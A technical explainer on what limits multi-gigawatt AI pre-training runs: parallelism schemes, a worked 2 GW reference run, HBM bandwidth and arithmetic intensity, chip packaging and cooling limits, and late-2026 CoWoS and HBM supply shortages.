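# What limits AI pre-training at multi-gigawatt scale: packaging, interconnects and algorithmic memory techniques

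## What a multi-gigawatt training run is and what can limit it

Pre-training is the first stage in building a large language model. A neural network processes trillions of tokens (fragments of words, or pieces of images and sound), and the training software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying large matrices. Developers split this computation across accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are chip packages made for neural-network arithmetic.

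These runs have grown quickly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 accelerators. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the scale of AI training, estimates that they needed about 27 megawatts. In November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest single site could draw about one gigawatt for its computing hardware, and Microsoft was building a site of more than two gigawatts. At that size, a developer may run short of chips, or have enough but leave much of their computing capacity unused. New hardware can help, as can methods that reduce the number of bytes a run has to store or move. Comparing the two requires knowing what the chips do during a run.

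### One training step

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the cluster processes one batch of tokens and then updates the weights.

The forward pass takes the batch through the network's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its weight matrices and passes the result, the token's activations, to the next layer. An operation called attention also mixes information between tokens in the same text. The chips read the weights from memory and keep many of the activations there because the backward pass needs them. At the end, the network produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed.

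The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse. For each layer, the chips reread the weights and stored activations to calculate the gradient, which has one number per weight showing how the error would change with that weight. They also calculate how the error would change with the layer's input, which the previous layer needs for its own calculation. Activations take up more memory as the forward pass proceeds and less as the backward pass proceeds, while gradients accumulate.

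Different chips process different parts of the batch, so they compute different gradients. In the gradient exchange, the chips average these gradients over the network so that every copy of the model is updated with the same values. For a model with 20 trillion parameters (another name for the weights), one full set of gradients takes up 40 terabytes at two bytes each.

An optimizer updates the weights by turning each weight's gradient into a change to that weight. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages per weight in memory between steps, one of the gradient and one of its square. The weights, gradients and optimizer values together make up the training state, which takes several times as much memory as the weights alone. The update needs little arithmetic, but it accesses all of that state.

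### Dividing the work among chips

Chips exchange data in a few standard patterns. A collective is a pattern in which many chips take part at once. With four chips, the main ones work like this:

- All-reduce: the chips hold the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and afterwards every chip holds the sum, 10.
- All-gather: each chip starts with a quarter of a list and ends with the whole list.
- Reduce-scatter: each chip starts with its own list of four numbers. Chip 1 ends with the sum of all the first numbers, chip 2 with the sum of all the second numbers, and so on.
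- All-to-all: each chip holds a different parcel for every chip, and every parcel goes to its address.

Software often performs an all-reduce as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, which gives the same result. If *n* chips pass the pieces around a ring, each chip sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the data. This is always less than twice the size of the data, but the number of hops grows with *n*, and so does the delay.

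Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide the work. Every chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. With four copies and 400 documents, each copy processes 100, and an all-reduce combines the gradients. The all-reduce can start with the last layers while the backward pass is still computing gradients for the earlier ones, so much of the communication can overlap with computation. The drawback is that every copy uses memory to store the same training state.

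Fully sharded data parallelism removes that duplication. Each of the four chips keeps a quarter of the weights, gradients and optimizer values. Just before a layer runs, an all-gather assembles its full weights on every chip, and the chips discard them after use. A reduce-scatter then leaves each chip with the summed gradients for its own quarter. The weights travel twice, once for each pass, and the gradients once. This is three transfers of the model's size, compared with two for a ring all-reduce, so sharding saves memory but increases traffic by about half.

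Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several chips. If a matrix has 8,000 columns, each of four chips can hold 2,000 of them and calculate a quarter of the output. The chips have to combine their results inside every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and they have little other work to do while they do so. Developers therefore usually confine tensor parallelism to the scale-up domain, the group of accelerators that share the fastest links, which is typically one rack.

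In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a stage, which is a run of consecutive whole layers. If 80 layers are split across four chips, chip 1 holds the first 20, chip 2 the next 20, and so on. Only the activations at the three boundaries between stages move between chips, so traffic is light, but chip 4 is idle until the first results reach it. Cutting the batch into *m* smaller portions shortens the wait. With *p* stages and a simple schedule, the idle share of the time is (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1). For four stages, that is 75% with a single portion and 20% with twelve.

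Expert parallelism is used in sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models. In a dense model, every token uses every weight. In a sparse model, a layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Such a model can hold 20 trillion parameters while each token uses only 2 trillion, its active parameters. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but the size of the training state and the volume of gradients depend on the total. Sparse models are attractive because they perform better for the same amount of arithmetic. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), a set of estimates on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov infers from a January 2025 paper that a model with eight times as many total parameters as active ones gains as much as a dense model would from three times the compute. With thirty times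 as many, he estimates that the gain is equivalent to about six times the compute.

The experts sit on different chips. Suppose four chips hold eight experts, two each in order, and the router picks experts 3 and 8 for a token on chip 1. The token's activations have to go to chips 2 and 4. In every layer that has experts, one all-to-all sends activations to the chips that hold the chosen experts, another brings the results back, and the backward pass repeats both.

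Large runs combine these methods. In a hypothetical run on 1,024,000 chips, 64 chips could share each layer through tensor and expert parallelism, 16 such groups could form a pipeline, and 1,000 copies of the pipeline could divide the batch.

### The reference run

The amount of arithmetic follows from a simple rule. In the forward pass each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). The backward pass contains two matrix multiplications of the same size, one for the weights' gradient and one for the input's, and adds 4. Hence

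C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. The rule omits the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the rate of useful operations divided by the chips' peak rate. Epoch AI gives 4e25 FLOP (a 4 followed by 25 zeros) for training Llama 3.1 405B over 72 days on 16,000 chips, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s, which works out to an MFU of 40%.

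The worked example used to compare limits below assumes a sparse model with 20 trillion parameters, 2 trillion of them active, trained for 90 days on a 2 GW supply.

- At 2 kW per accelerator, everything included, 2 GW runs 1 million accelerators.
- At a peak of 2.5e15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilization, they deliver 1e21 useful FLOP/s.
- Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, which gives 7.8e27 FLOP, or about 8e27.
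- Each token costs 6 × 2 trillion = 1.2e13 FLOP, so the run processes about 650 trillion tokens.
- A batch of 100 million tokens needs 1.2e21 FLOP. One step therefore takes about 1.2 seconds, and the run has about 6.5 million steps.

The power figure is low for current hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) takes its chip counts for SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis from SpaceX's stock-market filing. They total about 440,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips on 946 MW of IT power (the power of the computing hardware without its cooling), or 2.15 kW per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility draws 1.2 to 1.4 times its IT power at peak, or 2.6 to 3.0 kW per chip. A million such chips would need 2.6 to 3.0 GW, and 2 GW would run only 660,000 to 780,000 of them. The example still uses one million chips as a round number.

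The peak rate applies to Blackwell only for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch's total for Colossus 2 implies about 5e15 operations per second per chip at 8 bits. Nesov gives the same figure, and half that rate at 16 bits. With 8-bit arithmetic and equal utilization, the same million chips would deliver 1.6e28 FLOP in 90 days. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit rates is wider for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. By Nesov's estimates, which are not Nvidia's specifications, 2 GW of IT power would supply about 580,000 Rubin packages. Together they would have roughly the same 16-bit peak as the Blackwell chips on the same power, and more than twice the Blackwell chips' 8-bit peak.

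Ninety days is a moderate length for a training run. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months, and expected frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Extending the example run to nine months would triple its compute.

The token count is a stress case for the data supply, not a forecast. Nesov assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text, so training on 650 trillion would mean repeating all of them more than three times. He also estimates that the best ratio for a model of roughly this sparsity is about 120 tokens per active parameter, while the example uses 325. At his ratio, the same compute would train a model with about 3.3 trillion active parameters on 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI made a higher estimate of the data supply in 2024. Counting images, video and repeated passes, it expected the equivalent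 of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens to be available by 2030.

### Sites and runs in late 2026

No operating site is yet large enough for the reference run. Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November 2026 puts New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first with 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. Epoch expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Of the sites under construction, only Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin is planned to exceed 2 GW of IT power (2,263 MW, in 2028).

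Ranking sites by computing capacity changes the order. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia's previous-generation chip, and the reference run would need about 2.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site would reach 2.5 million in spring 2027, but Epoch's projections for individual sites show the first one passing that mark in November 2027. That is still before Fairwater is expected to reach 2 GW, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

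A site's capacity is also the most that one run there can use. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, and a developer may split its share between training, experiments and serving customers. A run can span several sites if the links between them are fast enough.

Published figures for the runs themselves lag behind the buildings, since most leading developers no longer disclose them.

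| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Reference run is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | Epoch AI, low precision | 380 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | Epoch AI, high precision | 210 times |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | Epoch AI, high precision | 17 times |
| Grok 4 | about 5e26 | Epoch AI, largest known run | 16 times |
| Largest models of 2026 | 1.3e27 | Nesov, inferred from power | 6 times |

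The last row is the weakest estimate because Nesov derives it from the power he thinks AI companies could spare for pre-training in late 2025, about 300 MW. He uses the same method to estimate 6e27 FLOP for a 1 GW run in 2027 and 2e28 FLOP for a 3 GW run in 2028, both with 8-bit arithmetic. The reference run lies between the two.

The published trend points to a similar date. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run with sixteen times the compute of Grok 4, which appeared in July 2025, would arrive in the first half of 2027. Individual developers do not follow the trend so evenly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's.

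### Where the time goes

The duration of a step has three parts:

step time = computation + exposed communication + idle time.

Computation is the time the chips spend on arithmetic. At their peak rate, the reference run's million chips would finish a step's 1.2e21 FLOP in 0.48 seconds, 40% of the 1.2 seconds the step actually takes. The chips run below their peak even while they calculate, for instance when memory cannot supply data fast enough. If they sustained 60% of the peak, computation would take 0.8 seconds, leaving 0.4 seconds for the rest of the step.

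Exposed communication is the part of the data exchange that does not overlap with computation. A half-second transfer adds no time if all of it overlaps with the backward pass. If only 0.4 seconds overlap, every chip waits 0.1 seconds. Idle time includes the other delays: gaps in the pipeline, waits for a slow chip, and restarts after a failure, averaged over all steps.

In a larger cluster, communication takes more time relative to computation if the batch stays the same size. The batch of 100 million tokens is only 100 tokens per chip. With twice as many chips, each would have half the arithmetic to do, but the gradients would be as large as before. Communication that had overlapped with computation would then lengthen each training step.

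### Three meanings of "dominate"

Saying that packaging or networking "dominates" at this scale can mean that it caps the number of chips, lowers their utilization, or sets a limit that adding chips cannot raise. A constraint may matter most in one of these senses and hardly at all in another.

The number of chips in a training run depends on how much electricity is available and how many chips the supply chain can make. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins processor dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. In 2024, Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM production were limiting chip output. It expected power to be the tightest limit for the rest of the decade, followed by chip manufacturing. A shortage of power or chips makes a run smaller but not less efficient.

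Utilization determines how much work a given set of chips gets done. If it fell from 40% to 30%, the reference run would lose as much computing as if 250,000 of its accelerators were switched off. Slow links, waiting and slow memory all lower utilization. The speed of each HBM stack limits how busy its processor can be, and the scarcity of stacks also limits how many accelerators exist.

A developer with enough money can make up for poor utilization by buying more chips, as long as the work divides among them. But training steps have to run one after another, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. Each step also has a minimum duration, because the layers have to run in order and messages take time to cross the cluster. Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed, but beyond the critical batch size they save few more. If the shortest step took 0.6 seconds and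 the batch stayed at 100 million tokens, a 90-day run would have time for 13 million steps, enough to process about twice as many tokens as the reference run. Even ten million accelerators could not process more. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the actual ceiling is much higher, at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP, or at least several hundred times the reference run.

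## The chip package and the speed of its memory

An Nvidia Rubin accelerator contains two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), two smaller dies that connect it to other chips, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The share of time the processor dies can spend computing depends on how fast the stacks supply them with weights and activations.

### Inside the package

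A memory stack consists of thin DRAM chips on top of a base die, which passes data between the chips and the processor. Micron's stack for Rubin has 12 layers and holds 36 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin*. Eight stacks provide 288 GB.

The stacks and processor dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin base with much finer wires than a circuit board. The interposer sits on the substrate, a thicker board that brings in power and carries signals to the rest of the server. In the original version of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. The B200 and B300, the two main Blackwell chips, use a version called CoWoS-L, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* notes. Its interposer is an organic base with small silicon bridges embedded only where neighbouring dies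 need dense wiring.

HBM is fast because it uses so many of these wires. The HBM4 standard gives each stack 2,048 data connections of up to 8 gigabits per second, or 2 TB/s in total, so eight stacks need more than 16,000 connections. A circuit board has no room for so many, and longer wires use more energy per bit. Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip that Nvidia announced in 2025, was to use memory outside the package. Each of its 512 connections was to run at 32 gigabits per second, several times faster than HBM's. But SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* put the chip's total memory bandwidth at 2 TB/s, compared with the 20.5 TB/s then planned for the standard Rubin.

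Nvidia joins two processor dies because it cannot make a single die as large as both together. Lithography machines print circuits on a wafer one field at a time, through a mask called a reticle, and a field covers only about 860 square millimetres. A larger die would also be more likely to contain a defect. Nvidia already allows for defects at the present size by selling Rubin with 896 working tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, out of 992. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* explains that this makes dies with certain faults usable. In the B300, the link between the two dies runs at 10 TB/s, faster than the package's memory at 8 TB/s, and software can treat the dies as one processor.

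### How large a matrix has to be

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate how much arithmetic a chip must do with each byte to stay busy. Suppose it multiplies a matrix of *M* × *K* numbers by one of *K* × *N*. This takes *MKN* multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. At one byte per number, the chip reads *MK* + *KN* bytes and writes *MN*, if every number crosses the memory link only once. Dividing the traffic by the arithmetic gives

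bytes per multiply-accumulate = 1/*M* + 1/*N* + 1/*K*.

An H100 can do about 1e15 multiply-accumulates per second at 8-bit precision, and its memory supplies 3.35e12 bytes per second, a ratio of about 299 multiply-accumulates per byte. Arithmetic and memory transfer take equal time when the sum above equals 1/299, which for square matrices means sides of about 896. Larger matrices reuse each number more often, so arithmetic limits the speed. With sides of 448, the chip does half as many multiply-accumulates per byte, so memory limits it to at most 50% of its peak.

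The same reasoning applies inside the processor. Data passes from HBM to a shared cache, then to smaller memories beside the arithmetic units, and at each stage the chip works on a smaller tile of the matrix. If transfers and arithmetic overlap, the slowest of these stages determines the overall speed.

Splitting a matrix multiplication over many chips reduces the number of multiply-accumulates each chip can do per byte. A multiplication with all three sides equal to 8,192 allows 2,731 per byte on a single chip. If 64 chips divide it along one side only, each works on a piece of 8,192 × 8,192 × 128, the figure drops to 124, and an H100 can reach at most 41% of its peak. If they divide every side by four, each piece is a cube with sides of 2,048 and the figure is 683, which is ample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that cubes minimise traffic both to memory and between chips.

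A multiplication can't always be a cube, because one of its three sides is the number of tokens that pass through the matrix together. In the hypothetical layout with 1,000 copies of the model, a batch of 100 million tokens gives each copy 100,000. If each copy cuts its share into 64 portions, a portion has about 1,560 tokens. With the simple schedule, that many portions leaves the copy's 16 pipeline stages idle 19% of the time. Each token uses a tenth of the reference model's weights, so an expert receives about 156 tokens per portion on average. The chips can then use each weight they read for only 156 multiply-accumulates, however wide the expert's matrices are. At 8 bits, each weight is one byte, and to reach its peak a B300 needs about 310 multiply-accumulates per byte and a Rubin 456. The B300 would therefore run these layers at no more than half its peak and the Rubin at about a third.

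Larger portions are one remedy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a pipeline schedule that postpones computing the weights' gradients to fill the idle time. It needs only 2*p* − 1 portions for *p* stages, or 31 in this example. Each expert would then get about 320 tokens, just enough for a B300 but only about 70% of what a Rubin needs. The schedule uses roughly twice as much memory as the interleaved schedule they compare it with. Larger batches also help, up to the critical batch size.

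### Whether the gap is widening

The makers' specifications show how the balance has changed. All rates in the table are for dense matrices. Nvidia also advertises higher rates for matrices in which half the numbers are zero, but ordinary pre-training does not use such matrices.

| Accelerator | 8-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | 4-bit peak (PFLOP/s) | HBM (GB) | HBM speed (TB/s) | FLOP per byte, 8-bit | FLOP per byte, 4-bit |
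|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 590 | none |
| B200 | 4.5 | 10 | 186 | 8 | 560 | 1,250 |
| B300 | about 5 | 15 | 288 | 8 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | 910 | 1,820 |
| Google TPU 8t | 6.3 | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | 965 | 1,930 |

The H100 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet, the Rubin figures from Nvidia's product page, and the B200 figures from Tom's Hardware. The B300's 8-bit rate is the estimate from Epoch AI's count for Colossus 2. The source for the TPU 8t, Google's new chip for pre-training, is Gupta and Mugazambi (2026). Their *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* states that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix unit, which implies the 8-bit rate in the table. In April 2026, heise online expected the first systems to run later that year (*Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*).

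At 8 bits, Nvidia's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth hardly changed between the H100 and Blackwell, then rose by about half with Rubin. The square matrix needed to keep the chip busy has grown from about 890 numbers on a side to about 1,370. Rubin needs the same size at 4 bits, because it does twice as much arithmetic per byte but each byte holds two numbers.

At 16 bits, the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth has fallen from 295 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 208 on Rubin. Nvidia put most of the additional arithmetic into the shorter formats. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts Rubin's gain over the GB200, a Blackwell system, at about 3.5 times for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times for 16-bit. Google's 8-bit ratio fell and then rose again. Google Cloud's figures for the TPU v6e give 1,120 operations per byte. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists 42.5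 exaFLOP/s over 9,216 chips for the v6e's successor, Ironwood, or 4.6 PFLOP/s per chip. With memory of about 7.4 TB/s per chip, that is about 625 operations per byte, compared with 965 for the TPU 8t. At 8 bits, the newest chips from both companies need about 50% more arithmetic per byte than the previous generation.

Memory speed has been hard to raise. To reach 22 TB/s per package, Nvidia asked its suppliers for HBM4 that ran well above the standard speed, and SemiAnalysis reported that the suppliers were struggling to deliver it. In September 2026 Nvidia lowered the published figure to 19.2 TB/s without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. Peak arithmetic stayed the same, so the change raised the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth by 15%.

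### Which parts of pre-training wait for memory

Memory limits large matrix multiplications only when the pieces are too small. Other operations do little arithmetic per byte at any size. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers, for example, moves six bytes per addition. At 8 TB/s, a B300 can do about 1.3 trillion such additions per second, less than a thousandth of its rate for matrix multiplication.

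Normalisation, which rescales each token's activations to a standard range, and the nonlinear functions between matrices belong to this group. These operations take little time because there are few of them. In a layer 10,000 numbers wide with an inner width of 40,000, one addition per activation would take about 1% as long as the forward matrix multiplications. Programmers can avoid most of this time by fusing operations, so that a single kernel (a program that runs on the accelerator) multiplies the matrices and normalises the result before it leaves the chip. The TPU 8t can also run normalisation on one unit while another multiplies matrices.

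Memory bandwidth also limits the optimizer update, and the time the update takes depends on how the chips divide the training state. Suppose the update moves about 30 bytes per weight. If each of the 1,000 copies of the model updated all 20 trillion weights on its 1,024 chips, every chip would move nearly 600 GB. That would take 73 milliseconds on a B300, or 6% of the reference run's step. If the copies split the update among themselves, as in fully sharded data parallelism, each chip needs less than a tenth of a millisecond.

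Attention used to be a more serious problem. For each token, the chip calculates a score against every token in the text. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, which the chip uses to average information from those tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head (one of many parallel copies of this calculation) produces 67 million scores, or 134 MB at two bytes each. A simple program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights and reads those again. This moves 537 MB, although the inputs and output total only about 8 MB for a head 128 numbers wide. The program does 32 multiply-accumulates per byte moved, while an H100 needs about 148 at 16 bits to keep its arithmetic units busy.

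Fused attention kernels, of which FlashAttention is the best known, never write the full table of scores to HBM. They work through it in small blocks:

1. The kernel loads a block of queries (the numbers that represent the tokens doing the comparing) into on-chip memory.
2. It loads a block of the other tokens, calculates the scores between the two blocks and adds their contribution to a running average.
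3. The softmax needs the sum over all tokens, which is not yet complete. The kernel keeps the largest score and the sum so far, and rescales the average whenever a new block changes them.
4. After the last block, it writes only the finished output and a few totals to HBM.

The backward pass recalculates the scores from the inputs instead of reading them from memory. The extra arithmetic takes less time than the memory traffic it replaces.

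With that traffic gone, the softmax can still slow the chip down because it needs exponentials, which the matrix units cannot calculate. Nvidia calls this a bottleneck and has designed Rubin to calculate 32-bit exponentials twice as fast as the first Blackwell chips, and 16-bit ones four times as fast. The size of the problem depends on text length. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave attention scores out of their model because texts are short relative to the layers' inner width during most of training. They acknowledge that attention can add memory traffic when a chip handles fewer tokens at a time than the text contains, which makes their results optimistic.

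### The limits of larger packages

A package with more processor dies and memory stacks could work on larger pieces of each matrix. But memory connects to the edges of the processor silicon, while arithmetic circuits fill its area, so doubling the sides of a square of silicon quadruples the space for arithmetic but only doubles the edge available for memory. The memory circuits also take up space that arithmetic circuits could use. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they occupy about 16% of Rubin's processor area.

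Chipmakers plan to move some of these circuits into the base die of the memory stack. Nvidia announced such a design for its partners' chips in August 2026. The company promises up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than the coming HBM4E standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth*.

Large packages also bend, because silicon and the organic materials around it expand by different amounts when heated. Intel has shown a test package 240 mm on each side, with the area of about 67 reticle fields, and Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warping in it. Bending makes it harder to align the thousands of solder bumps that connect the dies. Intel has reduced the distance between bumps from 45 to about 36 micrometres and is testing 25. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and broken connections become much more likely.

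AI chips already produce nearly as much heat as conventional cooling can remove. Tom's Hardware gives 1,200 watts for a B200 and 1,400 for a B300, and its article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts Rubin at 2,300. TSMC measured how much heat different designs could remove from a test package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks. Ahmad and colleagues report 1,900 to 2,300 watts for a package with a metal lid under a water-cooled plate, and 2,500 to 3,000 without the lid. Increasing the water flow soon stopped helping, because the paste-like layer between the silicon and the plate conducts heat too slowly. When TSMC formed tiny pillars on the back of the dies and ran water between them, the package could shed 5,300 watts. The memory is harder to cool this way. Microsoft cut channels into the processor of a working Nvidia chip, which lowered the processor's thermal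 resistance by 51 to 60%. The memory stayed under a cold plate, and its thermal resistance fell by only 27 to 37%.

The base also has a size limit. Factories make silicon interposers on round wafers 300 mm across. Only four square interposers with 100 mm sides fit on each wafer, which wastes 43% of the silicon. Assembly losses also grow with the number of chips. If each chip attaches correctly 99% of the time, 89% of packages with 12 chips work, but only 79% of those with 24. A faulty joint can ruin the whole package, including its expensive memory. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) lists yield risk and scrap costs among the drawbacks of silicon interposers.

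Several designs address these limits, and few of them are in products yet.

| Design | What it changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon bridges in an organic base | Removes the need for one large piece of silicon | Shipping in the B200 and B300 |
| Intel's EMIB-T bridges | Carry power straight up through the bridge, for faster memory | In testing; SemiAnalysis expects them in a future Google TPU |
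| Panel-sized bases | Replace round wafers with larger rectangular panels | Test packages |
| Liquid cooling inside the silicon | Removes the layer that holds back heat | Laboratory and server tests |
| Memory controller in the HBM base die | Frees processor area and edge | Announced; not in Rubin |
| Wafer-scale processors | Keep a whole wafer in one piece | Shipping from Cerebras |

Wafer-scale processors go furthest. Cerebras, an American chip company, prints the usual reticle-sized fields on a wafer but leaves them uncut and adds wires across the gaps between them. Data can then cross the wafer without passing through solder bumps or package wiring. The memory is SRAM, which sits among the arithmetic circuits and is much faster than HBM but takes up far more area per bit, so a wafer holds only tens of gigabytes. At one byte each, the weights of the reference model alone would take up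 20 TB, enough to fill the memory of hundreds of wafers. Cerebras can instead keep the weights in external memory and send them to the wafer layer by layer, but training then depends on the speed of the connection to that memory.

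## How many packages and memory stacks can be made

Every accelerator needs processor dies from advanced logic wafers, time on a packaging line and several stacks of HBM. Whichever runs out first limits the number of finished chips. If suppliers can deliver 8 million HBM stacks, dies for 1.5 million Rubin packages and packaging capacity for 1.2 million, Nvidia can build only one million packages, because each takes eight stacks. A developer with more money can get a larger share of those packages but can't quickly raise the total, because new factories take years to build.

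### Shares of supply and shares of cost

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% by value of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of its advanced logic, meaning wafers from the 3 to 5 nanometre processes.

The companies do not publish these quantities, so Epoch infers chip sales from revenue, adds the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD hold in stock, and multiplies by what each type of chip contains. It then divides by world supply, which it estimates separately for each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer and scales up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. For CoWoS, it interpolates between analysts' estimates of year-end capacity. For HBM, it uses Micron's figures for the size of the market, $18 billion in 2024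 and $35 billion in 2025.

The longer model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slightly lower shares for 2025, at 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of logic. Its figure for AMD is 55,000 CoWoS wafers, close to JP Morgan's 52,000. Its figure for Google is 81,000, while JP Morgan gives 96,000 for Broadcom, Google's chip partner, a total that may include other customers' chips.

AI companies can get more advanced logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, which use most of it. But hardly anyone else buys CoWoS packaging or HBM, so the four designers can grow only about as fast as the suppliers expand.

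Cost shares are weaker evidence of scarcity. Epoch AI finds that HBM rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. But a cost share depends on quantity as well as price. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of HBM, up from 141 GB in the older H200, so memory's share would have risen even if memory had been plentiful. Spending on packaging nearly doubled while its share fell, and a missing part stops production however small its share of the cost. The fall in packaging's share is also uncertain, since Epoch's ranges (14–24% and 11–19%) overlap.

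Cost shares show which price increases matter most. At late-2025 cost shares, a 20% rise in packaging prices would add 3% to the cost of a chip's components. *Nvidia всё же не будет экономить* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that the average HBM price will rise by 121% in 2027. That increase would add about 76% to the cost of the components.

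### From packaging to memory

At the end of 2023, TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. By Epoch AI's figures, monthly capacity reached 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers used 98% of capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025, when packaging was the scarcest input. Their share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. The remainder includes smaller customers' chips and errors in the estimates, so it is not necessarily spare capacity.

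HBM became scarcer over the same period. The four designers used about two thirds of it in 2024, when Chinese companies were still large buyers. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls took effect. Nvidia and Google then moved to chips with more memory, and the four designers' share reached 97% in the last quarter of 2025. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI identifies memory as the bottleneck from 2025 and expects it to remain so through 2027.

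### Did packaging ease in 2026?

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), a consultancy report, argues that the limit has moved from CoWoS packaging to HBM, and in particular to which memory makers Nvidia certifies as suppliers. It cites a TrendForce projection that the shortfall in CoWoS supply would narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end, as capacity rose to between 120,000 and 140,000 wafers a month.

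TSMC's own statements are less reassuring. In July its chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still described all three as in short supply. But on 15 October its chief financial officer promised enough CoWoS capacity to meet customers' demand (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

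Later that month, Taiwanese media reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 10 to 20%, which TSMC has not confirmed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* adds that packaging equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. A Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and a Rubin chip could take seven times as long. The shortfall may well have narrowed, but packaging still limits output.

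The memory shortage looks worse. SK hynix (2026), which, like Samsung and Micron, makes HBM, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). The call transcript in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, shows that customers were asking for more than twice what SK hynix could supply.

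These claims should be discounted somewhat, because SK hynix benefits if customers expect scarcity, and buyers in a shortage often ask for more than they need. "Sold out" also includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements cover just over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. But those agreements include deposits, and SK hynix bases its estimate of the rest on customers' specific purchasing plans. In May, Epoch AI also described all three makers as effectively sold out.

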